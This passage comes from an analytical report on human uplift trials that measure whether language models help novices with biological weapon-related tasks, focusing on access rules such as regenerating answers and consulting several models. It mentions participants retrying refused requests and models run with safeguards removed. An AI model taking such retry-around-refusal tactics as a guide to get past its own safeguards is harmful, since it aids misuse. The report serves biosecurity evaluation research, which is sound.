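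According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes misled participants. Resampling would do little to fix an incomplete question, because every new answer would be based on the same incomplete information. A second model might help if it prompted the user for details that the first one didn't. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at eliciting missing details. Even so, when a person gets only a third of what a model can do, extra answers may help less than a better conversation with the model.

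### Does training or a better display help?

Telling people how models work can change how they respond to inconsistent answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants saw answers from a language model, some consistent and some not. Participants in every group relied less on the inconsistent answers, and those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines relied on them even less. But whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on reliance, so the video may have made people more cautious without making them better at telling which answers were correct.

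Kim, Vaughan and colleagues came closer to teaching the skill. In a preliminary session, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried them again with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for sources or a step-by-step explanation. The session had no control group, so it cannot show how much the suggestions helped. There seems to be no randomised experiment that trains people to compare answers and then measures whether they choose better.

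Attempts to display conflicting answers more usefully have had mixed results. Swoopes and colleagues coloured similar sentences across the ten answers to make them easier to compare. They found no significant effect on trust or workload, though with 19 people they could have detected only a large one. In an earlier experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI system whether or not it was right. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability, but they did not test such a display in their own experiment.

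In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' main experiment, people given links to sources accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. Links may have helped because a source can provide new information about the question, while another answer from the same model may only show what that model tends to say. If so, participants will gain more from a second answer if they use it to decide what to look up than if they count it as a vote.

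### From quick questions to long projects

Most of these experiments used short questions with two possible answers. Mishra and colleagues' participants typically finished in 17 minutes, and Tsuchiya and Baba's in about 50. A trial of laboratory work can last for weeks, and several of the findings may not apply to such a trial.

Comparing answers is probably harder in a long project than in these experiments. Researchers supplied the extra answers, and Tsuchiya and Baba checked that people had read them. Someone planning months of work has to decide which of several hundred answers to double-check. She may also have to compare two ten-page plans that differ in a single quantity, which is much harder than noticing Germany in one passage and the United Kingdom in another.

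In other ways a long project makes comparing answers easier. Mishra and colleagues never told participants whether they had been right, so nobody could learn when to trust the advice. Someone working on a long project can gradually learn from failed attempts which model to trust, and has more reason to check answers than someone paid £2.50 to judge used cars. A determined actor could practise for months, and might pay an expert to settle the most important disagreements.

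The tendency to trust repeated answers seems the most likely finding to carry over to long projects, because a mistake that a model makes every time still looks like a correct answer until something fails. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. A three-point gain in predicting incomes gives no basis for estimating how much three models would add to eight weeks of laboratory work.

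## Reading the access rules of single-model biology trials

Before asking how much regenerated answers or second opinions would have added to a published trial, a reader has to find out whether the participants already had them. Abstracts rarely say. The answer may be in the methods, in an appendix or in a remark about security, and often it is nowhere. Six questions help in looking for it:

1. Which models did participants have? The exact version matters, and so does whether it still refused dangerous requests.
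2. Could they regenerate answers, with a button or in a new conversation?
3. Could they use other models? The rule may differ between the arms.
4. Could they use tools that combine answers, or agents? An agent is a model that carries out several steps by itself, such as searching the web and then writing a report.
5. What limits did the researchers set on time or on the number of queries?
6. Did they log what participants did with the AI, and did they publish it?

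A trial report may describe an action as allowed, describe it as forbidden, or not mention it, and an action it doesn't mention wasn't necessarily forbidden. Suppose a report on a crossword experiment says only that one arm had "a chatbot and the internet". That phrase doesn't establish whether participants were allowed to open a rival chatbot in another browser tab. A reader who assumes they weren't will attribute the result to a restriction that may never have existed, while one who assumes they were will imagine people comparing chatbots when perhaps nobody thought of it.

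### Five trials from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, compares plans by teams playing attackers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its open models, includes a chemical and biological study. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covers trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran the small Los Alamos trial in a real laboratory.

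| Trial | Participants | Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Five written research tasks | Up to 5 hours | Slightly more accurate with AI, not statistically significant |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | A written plan | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | No significant difference |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Teams of two | Planning scenarios | 6 hours | No significant gain |
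| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan | Up to two days | With other tests, left Anthropic unable to rule out a dangerous gain |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory novices | A routine laboratory exercise | About three days, with a second attempt | First attempt: 3 of 5 finished with AI, 1 of 5 without |

The three trials from 2024 are history as far as their results go, because they tested models that are now several generations old. Their access rules are still worth reading, since later trials face the same choices. For the trials at OpenAI, RAND and Los Alamos, the six questions have these answers:

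| Question | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | GPT-4, in two versions | One of two unnamed models for each team | ChatGPT o1 |
| Regenerating answers? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other models? | AI arm: not stated. Control arm: forbidden | Not stated | AI arm: not stated. Control arm: forbidden |
| Combining tools or agents? | GPT-4's own tools switched off; others not stated | Not stated | "Deep research" mode encouraged; others not stated |
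| Limits? | 5 hours; no query limit stated | 80 hours each; no query limit stated | Two attempts; no query limit stated |
| Use logged and reported? | Queries saved, message counts published | Chats saved and reviewed, no counts | Participants observed, no counts |

### A model's name is not enough

OpenAI gave its biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The biologists had both more expertise and a model that refused less often, so the trial cannot show which explains their larger gain. A rough check found refusals (and a few technical errors) in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists', and OpenAI noticed that students lost time to refusals.

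Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

Mouton and colleagues withheld the names of their two models so that individual examples would not misrepresent either one. On a nine-point scale for how workable a plan was, teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, teams with the first model 3.64 and teams with the second 2.96. The first model refused so many detailed questions that most of its teams went back to searching the web. The second answered more freely, but its teams had to spend time checking its answers. No team had both models, so the trial did not test the effect of letting participants compare answers across models.

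Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the AI group in Anthropic's trial had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. This comes closer to measuring the model's knowledge, because participants don't spend time on refusals, but it also makes the result hard to compare with the result from OpenAI's students.

The Los Alamos work shows how much can depend on the choice of model. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes the laboratory's evaluations when it was using GPT-4o. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were designing their trial, they had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away after the researchers switched to o1 in its "deep research"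 mode. A volunteer who regenerated the first model's answer might have got the same mistake again, whereas consulting a second model might have exposed it.

### Bans that cover only the control arm

OpenAI told participants in its control arm that using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, would disqualify them. A supervisor in the room watched the biologists' screens. Participants in the AI arm were told they could use whatever source they found most helpful, including the model, internet search and their own knowledge. Taken literally, this would allow them to use another company's chatbot. OpenAI may not have intended that, but it did not publish a rule against it.

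Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise limited the control arm to "non-AI resources" and gave the other arm o1 and the internet. The stricter rule for the control arm makes sense. If participants in the AI arm use a second chatbot, the trial still compares AI with no AI, and the only drawback is that it becomes harder to tell which model helped.

In the RAND report, each team interacted with its designated model "exclusively through a custom chat interface". This restricts how a team reached its own model but does not ban the use of others. The other restrictions listed in the report limited teams to English-language sources and barred them from using print or the dark web. The teams probably did use only their designated model, since the whole design depended on it, but the correct entry for access to other models is "not stated".

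None of the three reports mentions regenerating answers, though it was probably possible in at least two of the trials. RAND's teams received a short guide that covered how message threads work, which suggests that they could start new ones. OpenAI's figures of 30 student conversations with refusals, about 10% of the total, imply about 300 conversations. That is an average of about 12 for each of the 25 students in the AI arm, who had five tasks. Unless OpenAI was using "conversation" in an unusual sense, students opened new ones freely and could have asked the same question twice, though we don't know whether any did.

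The RAND teams' comments come closest to evidence of repeated asking. One team said its model sometimes took four or five attempts to answer, but that team was trying to get any answer at all rather than several to compare. Another team called the answers "inconsistent at best" and thought the time spent verifying them might have cancelled out the benefit.

### Tools, time and second attempts

OpenAI switched off GPT-4's web browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledges that they could have made the model noticeably more useful. In Meta's trial the same year, the AI teams had a model that could search the web, retrieve documents and run code. Running code lets people check some answers without asking again, and in Ma and Zhang's mathematics experiment it worked better than a second model. Meta still found no significant gain. The two trials used different models and tasks,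 so comparing them can't show how much the tools helped.

In the Los Alamos trial, a rule of one query per question would have done little to limit use of the model, because a single request in "deep research" mode sets off a series of searches. The extra work also had a drawback, as some participants said that o1's long replies slowed them down.

A time limit restricts resampling only if participants run out of time, and in OpenAI's trial most did not. The median biologist finished in 3.03 hours and the median student in 3.16, out of five allowed, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. Most participants in the AI arm presumably had time to ask again and compare answers, but chose to stop. A determined actor would have less reason to stop early. RAND's three-person teams had up to 240 hours of work in total, so a few minutes on a second answer would have used little of their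 time.

The Los Alamos trial allowed a different kind of second chance, a second attempt with brief guidance from an expert. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it completed all the steps. After the second, four with AI and three without it had done so. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended protein. The AI group's lead fell from two people to one, but in a trial of ten people either lead could easily be chance. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting the wording of a further prompt, so the trial measured the effect of AI plus some human coaching. The six questions don't cover such coaching, so it is worth checking for separately.

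### What the logs can show

The access rules are a poor guide to what participants did. OpenAI published how many messages participants sent and how many web pages they opened for each answer. Some participants in the AI arm never used the model, and others used only the model. OpenAI let them choose because real users would also have that choice, and it notes that the result may therefore understate what the model can do.

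RAND's logs prevented a serious misreading. The best plan of all, with a score of 5.24, came from an extra team of people who were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or military operations. An ordinary team with the same model and the same scenario scored 3.24. Without the logs, this would look like strong evidence that skilled prompting helps. But the chats and the researchers' conversations with the team suggested that its success came from careful reading of the scientific literature, and that the model had contributed little. (The plan also missed the final round of review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

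Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team made more difference than access to AI. This affects the precision of the result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early trials, gives RAND's sample as 45 people, but they wrote only 15 plans, and the main comparison used 12 of them. Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64, so a difference of that size would be common even if AI had no effect. The researchers estimated that the trial could have detected a change of about one point, so they would probably have missed a half-point gain from a second model.

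Neither OpenAI nor RAND reported how often participants repeated a question, although both saved the chats. If those records still exist, researchers could search them for questions that appear in more than one conversation and check whether the participant's final answer followed the first reply, the second or neither. This would cost far less than a new trial and would show how often people ask twice without being told to.

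### Has practice changed?

Researchers gave participants several models as early as 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists an exercise from that year that tested four chatbots with 9 to 12 undergraduates. It had no comparison with the internet, so it could not show what the chatbots added. The 2024 trials that made this comparison assigned each participant only one model.

Human trials were still uncommon among developers in 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies that year and credited only Anthropic with one. In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its newest model, Anthropic reported that novices did somewhat better with AI, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic describes this as a precaution, because the model's results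 had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education to develop biological weapons. The acquisition trial was one of about ten kinds of biological and related tests in the model's system card, so a different access rule in that trial might not have changed the decision.

Anthropic has since tested experts as well. In 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates took part in its trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, unlike the null results of 2024, though none of the plans was fully workable. Another Anthropic system card lists a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" run by the company, so human trials seem to have become a more regular part of its testing.

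The access rules have changed less. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Participants spent six hours writing a plan without the model. One group returned for four hours on a second day to revise their plans with a single model, presented under an invented name. Because only that group returned, any improvement could be partly due to the extra time. A fair comparison would need a group that also returned but worked without AI.

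Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares two models, both given aliases. Ten people used Beam, the company's new open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and ten used Kimi K3, a rival that was already available. This design can test whether releasing Beam would add anything to what people can already get, which an internet-only control arm cannot. But the median score was zero in both groups. With scores this low, a trial has little chance of showing a difference between the models or a benefit from using them together.

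Two trials from 2026, one by Hong and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, gave each participant several models. Tests of one particular model have added expert participants and comparisons between models, but the examples here still mostly give each person one model at a time.

### Why researchers test one model

The most important reason to limit a trial to one model is attribution. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot helps people repair sewing machines. It gives one group the new chatbot and three older ones, and the other group only the internet. The success rate is 30% in the first group and 20% in the second. The new chatbot might be responsible for all ten percentage points, or for none of them if the older ones were just as good. This result tells the company very little about whether to release the new chatbot, whereas a trial with only the new chatbot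 would at least tie the gain to that product.

Confidentiality is another reason to limit participants to one model, particularly before a release. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* exercise used an alias so that participants could not identify the model or its developer. An alias is harder to maintain when participants can compare the model directly with familiar products, because they may recognise its style or notice that it is better than anything on the market. An alias may also prevent participants from trusting or distrusting the model because of its brand's reputation.

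Security is another reason to limit participants to one model. OpenAI ran its models on isolated servers behind an encrypted connection and opened access only for the experiment. The biologists worked at a secure site and had to hand over their phones. If they had also used other companies' chatbots, their questions about dangerous biology would have gone to servers that OpenAI did not control. The other models would also have kept their normal safeguards unless those companies agreed to remove them. Participants would then have been comparing a model that answered everything with models that refused, which would have done little to help them check its answers.

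Finally, more conditions cost more. OpenAI mentions participants' pay, software and security as the main expenses. Letting the existing AI arm use extra models might add only a few subscriptions. But to measure what those models contributed, OpenAI would have needed another arm of 25 biologists and 25 students, for a total of 150 participants. RAND would have needed four more teams and up to 960 more hours of work to test a third model across its four scenarios. Every additional participant also learns something about dangerous biology, which is partly why OpenAI kept its numbers down.

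These are good reasons for leaving out other companies' models, but they hardly apply to regenerating an answer from the model under test. Researchers can still attribute any gain to that model, the questions stay on the same servers, the model's identity stays hidden, and the trial needs no extra participants unless the researchers want to measure the effect of regenerating separately. A trial that has to limit people to one model can therefore let them regenerate its answers as often as they like, and say so in the methods.

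## Two biology trials that gave participants several models

Two trials published in February 2026 gave each participant a choice of leading models. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, ran theirs in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, set tasks that participants could do at a computer. The laboratory trial found no significant gain on its main measure and the computer trial found a large one, so access to several models does not by itself determine a trial's result.

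### What the rules allowed

The six questions about access rules have these answers for the two trials:

| Question | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models, without safety classifiers | Models from the same three companies and some others, with safeguards |
| Regenerating answers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other models? | Free switching among the three companies, or several models at once; all others blocked | Free choice within one tool; models outside it not stated |
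| Combining tools or agents? | Not stated | Gemini Deep Research allowed; others not stated |
| Limits? | 39 sessions of four hours; no query limit stated | 1.5 to 13 hours per task; one Deep Research request an hour |
| Use logged and reported? | Prompts, tokens and each company's share | Each model's share of messages, and themes in participants' notes |

Hong and colleagues chose the three companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks. They blocked other models, such as Grok, so that the help would vary less in strength between participants. Neither paper mentions regenerating answers, but participants in both trials could probably do it, because researchers who let people take a question to another company's model would have had little reason to stop them from asking the same model again.

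The closest thing to a limit on resampling was a rule allowing one request an hour to Deep Research, a Gemini mode that searches the web and writes a long report. On a test with a 90-minute limit, a participant could get at most two reports. Participants used the mode in 37.5% of tasks.

The choice of models also grew during both trials. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, though only 11% of participants used it. Adding models mid-trial resembles what people experience outside a trial, but it makes the treatment harder to define and repeat.

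### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave participants goals and left them to find a procedure and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try again as often as they liked. The primary outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet.

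In this table, the rates for most single tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios that the researchers published.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | +4 points |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +14 points |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 points |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 points |
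| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Only the result for growing cells came near statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without). The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so a single result like this is weak evidence. But the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI seems to have helped people get further, even if it didn't help more of them finish.

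Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Since the interval ends below 3, a tripling is unlikely, at least for people like these using models from mid-2025.

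That upper end also limits how much Claude and Gemini can have added for people who already had ChatGPT. Their contribution is part of the total gain, so it could be larger than the total only if people with ChatGPT as their only model would have done worse than people with just the internet.

### How little the main result can rule out

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which is a rise to about 17%.

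Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

Active Site attributes the low numbers to multiplying probabilities, since a person has to succeed at all three tasks. But success at the tasks was not independent. Everyone who produced the virus had already grown cells, because the rules required it. If the DNA and virus tasks had been unrelated, about 18% × 12%, or 2%, of the internet group would have completed everything, but 6.6% did. Some people were evidently better at the work overall than others. When the same few people succeed at each task, small gains at each step compound less than in the camera repair example.

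People are already using the trial to estimate risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of respondents' forecasts of biological risk narrowed greatly after they learned the results, though they had also seen each other's forecasts, which could narrow the range by itself. They predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Forecasters who reason this way will also lower their estimates if a restrictive access rule lowers a trial's result, unless they know about the rule and allow for it.

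### Did heavier users do better?

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Gemini for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%.

These shares show that the group used all three companies' models, but not that anyone compared them. The shares could be the same whether three people each stuck to a different model or all divided their time equally among the three. Someone who used all three may also have asked each about different things. Hong and colleagues don't report how many answers participants regenerated or how many questions a participant put to more than one model. The records needed to count these probably exist, since 75 people sending 23 prompts a day each comes to more than 60,000 prompts over the trial.

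Hong and colleagues report that people who used the models more did not perform better, which they take as evidence against a simple relationship between the amount of AI help and success. This is only weak evidence that extra answers don't help. The researchers could test the relationship only on growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. For growing cells, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with either a moderate disadvantage or a large benefit for heavier users.

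A larger sample would not fix two other problems. Participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of asking. Token counts also mostly reflect the length of the text, so someone who has one model write a twenty-page plan uses far more tokens than someone who puts a short question to three models and compares the replies.

### Questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants. The 47 who had a technical background and could program typically did one coding task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. The other ten, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating removes differences between people from the comparison, but the results on six of the eight task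 sets, about 200 questions in all, depend on the habits of ten people.

Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. That makes them less typical of novices, but perhaps a little closer to a determined actor, who would have had time to practise.

Overall, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, an increase of about 12 percentage points, or roughly 3.5 times the rate without AI. The paper's abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), not the ratio of the two accuracy rates.

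The starting point is low partly because several tests require a person to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. With four statements, random guessing succeeds one time in 16.

The gain also varied between tasks. On one coding task, the average score was 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. On a long virology exercise, the group without AI scored slightly higher, at 58.2% to 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect this turned a search problem, where AI would have helped, into a reading problem.

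Scale AI says the trial shows that a novice with a language model can, in some cases, approximate years of study in hours. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, for example, novices scored 27.7% and experts 22.2%. But the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices on that test could take up to an hour and a half. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a novice with AI knows as much as an expert, or that the novice would still score higher if the expert had the same tools and time.

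### Novices with AI and models without novices

Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions to models working alone. On most tests, the best model scored higher than the people using models.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology laboratory techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogen laboratory work | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
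| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

On the first test, a participant who copied every answer from a model that scores 49.2% would have got nearly twice as many questions right as the novices did. This 24-point gap is much larger than the few points that a vote or a second model usually adds. On this test, at least, most people had more to gain from using one answer well than from collecting others.

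Having several models to choose from may have caused part of the gap. Participants chose from a long list without knowing which model was best, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular, handled only 33.5% of the messages. Participants who used weaker models would have lowered the average. The published scores cannot separate this effect from the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour, that people relied on the models too little. They found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but this is a correlation, and easier questions may have led to both more deference and better scores.

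The result for Humanity's Last Exam looks like the exception, and the researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly useful on open-ended questions. The evidence for that is slight. The set had 18 questions with one participant each, so 27.8% corresponds to five right answers, and the best model's rate corresponds to about four. The researchers stopped collecting data on this set early because participants had found some of its questions posted in full online, but a single looked-up answer would still account for most of the lead over the best model.

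Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, and both groups were overconfident. When people were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI improved calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

That is true at any level of high confidence, but people with AI also reported high confidence much more often. Suppose, for example, that out of 100 answers, people with AI are fully confident of 60 and people without it of 20. At the rates above, the first group would be fully confident of 33 wrong answers and the second of 13. For someone planning a long project, the number of mistakes she sees no need to check may matter more than how well her confidence is calibrated. Agreement between models might add to that number, but the researchers did not measure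 confidence separately for people who had compared models.

### How many people compared models?

Zhang and colleagues come closest to describing what people do when they have several models. They asked participants to write reflections after each task, then used a language model to label the themes. By this count, 83.1% of participants with AI tried to verify a model's output, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

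Neither figure measures cross-model comparison. The verification label covers any check, including one against a manufacturer's data sheet or a database. "Comparison uncertainty" means doubt about which model's answer to trust, but in one example given to the labelling model, a participant worries only that ChatGPT may have made something up. Some of the 51.9% may never have opened a second model. Others may have compared models regularly and either felt no uncertainty or not written about it.

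The percentages do not seem to refer to 57 people either. No whole number out of 57 gives 83.1% or 51.9%, but 64 and 40 out of 77 do. The other percentages for the AI condition also fit 77, and those for the control condition fit 68. Since most participants were in only one condition, 57 people cannot make up groups of 77 and 68. The researchers may have counted each person once for every task set. If so, the ten people who answered the written questions could account for as many as 60 of the 77 records, and the figure of "about half of participants" could mostly reflect the habits of a few people.

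The labels may not be fully reliable. "LLM refusal" appears in 22.1% of the control records, although nobody in the control condition had a language model that could refuse. It may record cases where the labelling model declined to process a note. Whatever the reason, the percentages are better evidence that checking was common than of how common it was.

The notes that the paper reproduces are more informative. One participant got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini about whether plain water would work for a step in a procedure. Gemini gave reasons why it could cause a problem, and Claude had missed them. The participant took this as a warning against relying on a single answer and did outside research to settle the question. Consulting a second model exposed a possible mistake and showed the participant what to look up, which is what advocates of the practice hope for.

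Another participant reported not feeling stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers. Trusting that agreement may have been justified, but it would also lead a participant to accept a mistake that several models share. A third, working without AI, thought comparing models' responses would have helped rule out wrong answers and saved a lot of research time. The notes are too few to tell which experience was typical.

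Another hint that checking mattered is the researchers' estimate that AI increased by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which people corrected a major error. They suggest that these corrections may explain more of the gain than explanations do, even though only 12% of participants said the models were most useful for detecting errors, compared with 35% for explaining concepts. However, the interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and the unadjusted difference is much smaller (16.9% with AI and 10.3% without). Even if the effect is real, people could have corrected their errors with one model as well as with several.

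### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

In the laboratory trial, participants who could consult OpenAI's o3 for eight weeks did not finish the core tasks more often than those who could not. This result is puzzling because o3, one of the models that Hong and colleagues provided, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR notes in its essay on the trial.

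One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by watching and practising and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. If lack of hands-on practice was the main obstacle, a second answer would have added little, because reading a better description of a movement doesn't give people practice at it.

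SecureBio and RAND have since analysed the participants' conversations with the models, in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues thank Mak and Sanders for helping with the trial, so the analysis is not fully independent of it, but the trial's own results suggest the same thing. AI was associated with the largest gain in growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues report that models often got these wrong. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than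 the others, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

A second answer might correct wrong advice, but the participants already had models from three companies and were free to compare them. Either they seldom asked twice, or the second answer repeated the mistake, or they saw that the answers conflicted and could not tell which was right. An invented example shows how far the last possibility can set a participant back.

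Suppose an amateur beekeeper puts 100 questions to a model and gets 30 wrong answers. A second model is right on 12 of those 30, repeats the mistake on 12 and makes a different mistake on 6. It is also wrong on 10 of the 70 questions that the first model got right. The two models' answers therefore conflict on 28 questions, 18 that the first model got wrong and 10 that it got right. If she picks between the conflicting answers at random, she will be right on 11 of the 28 on average, compared with 10 if she had used only the first model. If she can check the answers by looking inside the hive, she can get up to 22 right.

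Participants in the laboratory trial could check their work by sending the DNA from their experiments for sequencing, which gave a result within a day, and could then try again. A second opinion would have been most useful before that wait, and only if they could judge it quickly. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often did not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. If novices asked incomplete questions, that would also help explain the gap between the results of the trial and the benchmark, whose questions experts had written in technical terms.

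Researchers could use the transcripts to find out how often the second answer would have repeated the mistake. They could run each prompt that produced wrong advice ten times on the same model and several times on the others, then count how often the same error came back. Mistakes in working out a long sequence probably vary from one attempt to the next, and if so, regenerating the answer would have exposed many of them. A wrong choice of material may reflect a convention that all the models learned, like the units that misled Liu's panel in science. These are guesses, but testing them would cost little compared with a new trial if the models from mid-2025 are still available.

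### Why neither trial isolates the benefit of several models

Zhang and colleagues wanted their trial to include the cross-checking that single-model trials leave out, but their design cannot measure the effect of that checking. Like Hong and colleagues, they compared people who had many models with people who had none, and neither trial had a group with only one model.

Zhang and colleagues had no third group that could use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nothing in their paper rules out any of the following scores for such a group. A score of 17% would mean that the other models added nothing. A score of 12% would mean that the other models accounted for 5 of the 12 points gained. A score of 20% could mean that choosing among models wasted people's time or led them to weaker ones.

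Sorting the existing participants by how many models they used would not solve this, because people who consult three models may be more careful or more confused than people who consult one, and either difference would affect their scores regardless of the models. Records from the computer trial could narrow the possibilities. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, and the tool logged their queries, except those to Deep Research. Researchers could check whether guesses improved more often after participants took a question to a second model than after they asked the first model again. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because participants chose when to switch.

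Comparing these trials with single-model trials is no more reliable. OpenAI and RAND gave each participant one model in 2024 and found no significant gain, while Zhang and colleagues gave participants several and found a large gain. But the models had improved by then, and Hong and colleagues' participants also had several models and showed no significant gain on the main outcome. In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists a single, much newer model and did find a significant gain. The age of the models and the kind of task also varied across these trials, and either could easily matter more than the number of models.

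## Access rules in cyber trials

Participants in many cyber exercises learn within seconds whether an answer is right, whereas those in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had to wait until the next day to learn whether their DNA was right. These exercises are often capture-the-flag puzzles, in which people search a practice computer system for a hidden piece of text, the "flag", and submit it to a website that accepts or rejects it. Someone with five conflicting answers can try them all instead of judging which is the most plausible. Extra answers should therefore be more useful here than in laboratory work, as long as trying them takes little time or effort.

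### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Suppose an online puzzle hides a word in the pattern of stamps on an old postcard, and a model finds the word one time in five. Five independent answers include the right word 67% of the time. If the website checks guesses instantly and without limit, a player who submits all five also wins 67% of the time, so coverage turns fully into success. Other rules would give her a lower chance with the same five answers:

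| Rule | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Free, instant, unlimited guesses | 67% |
| Each guess takes two and a half hours, and she has eight hours | 49% |
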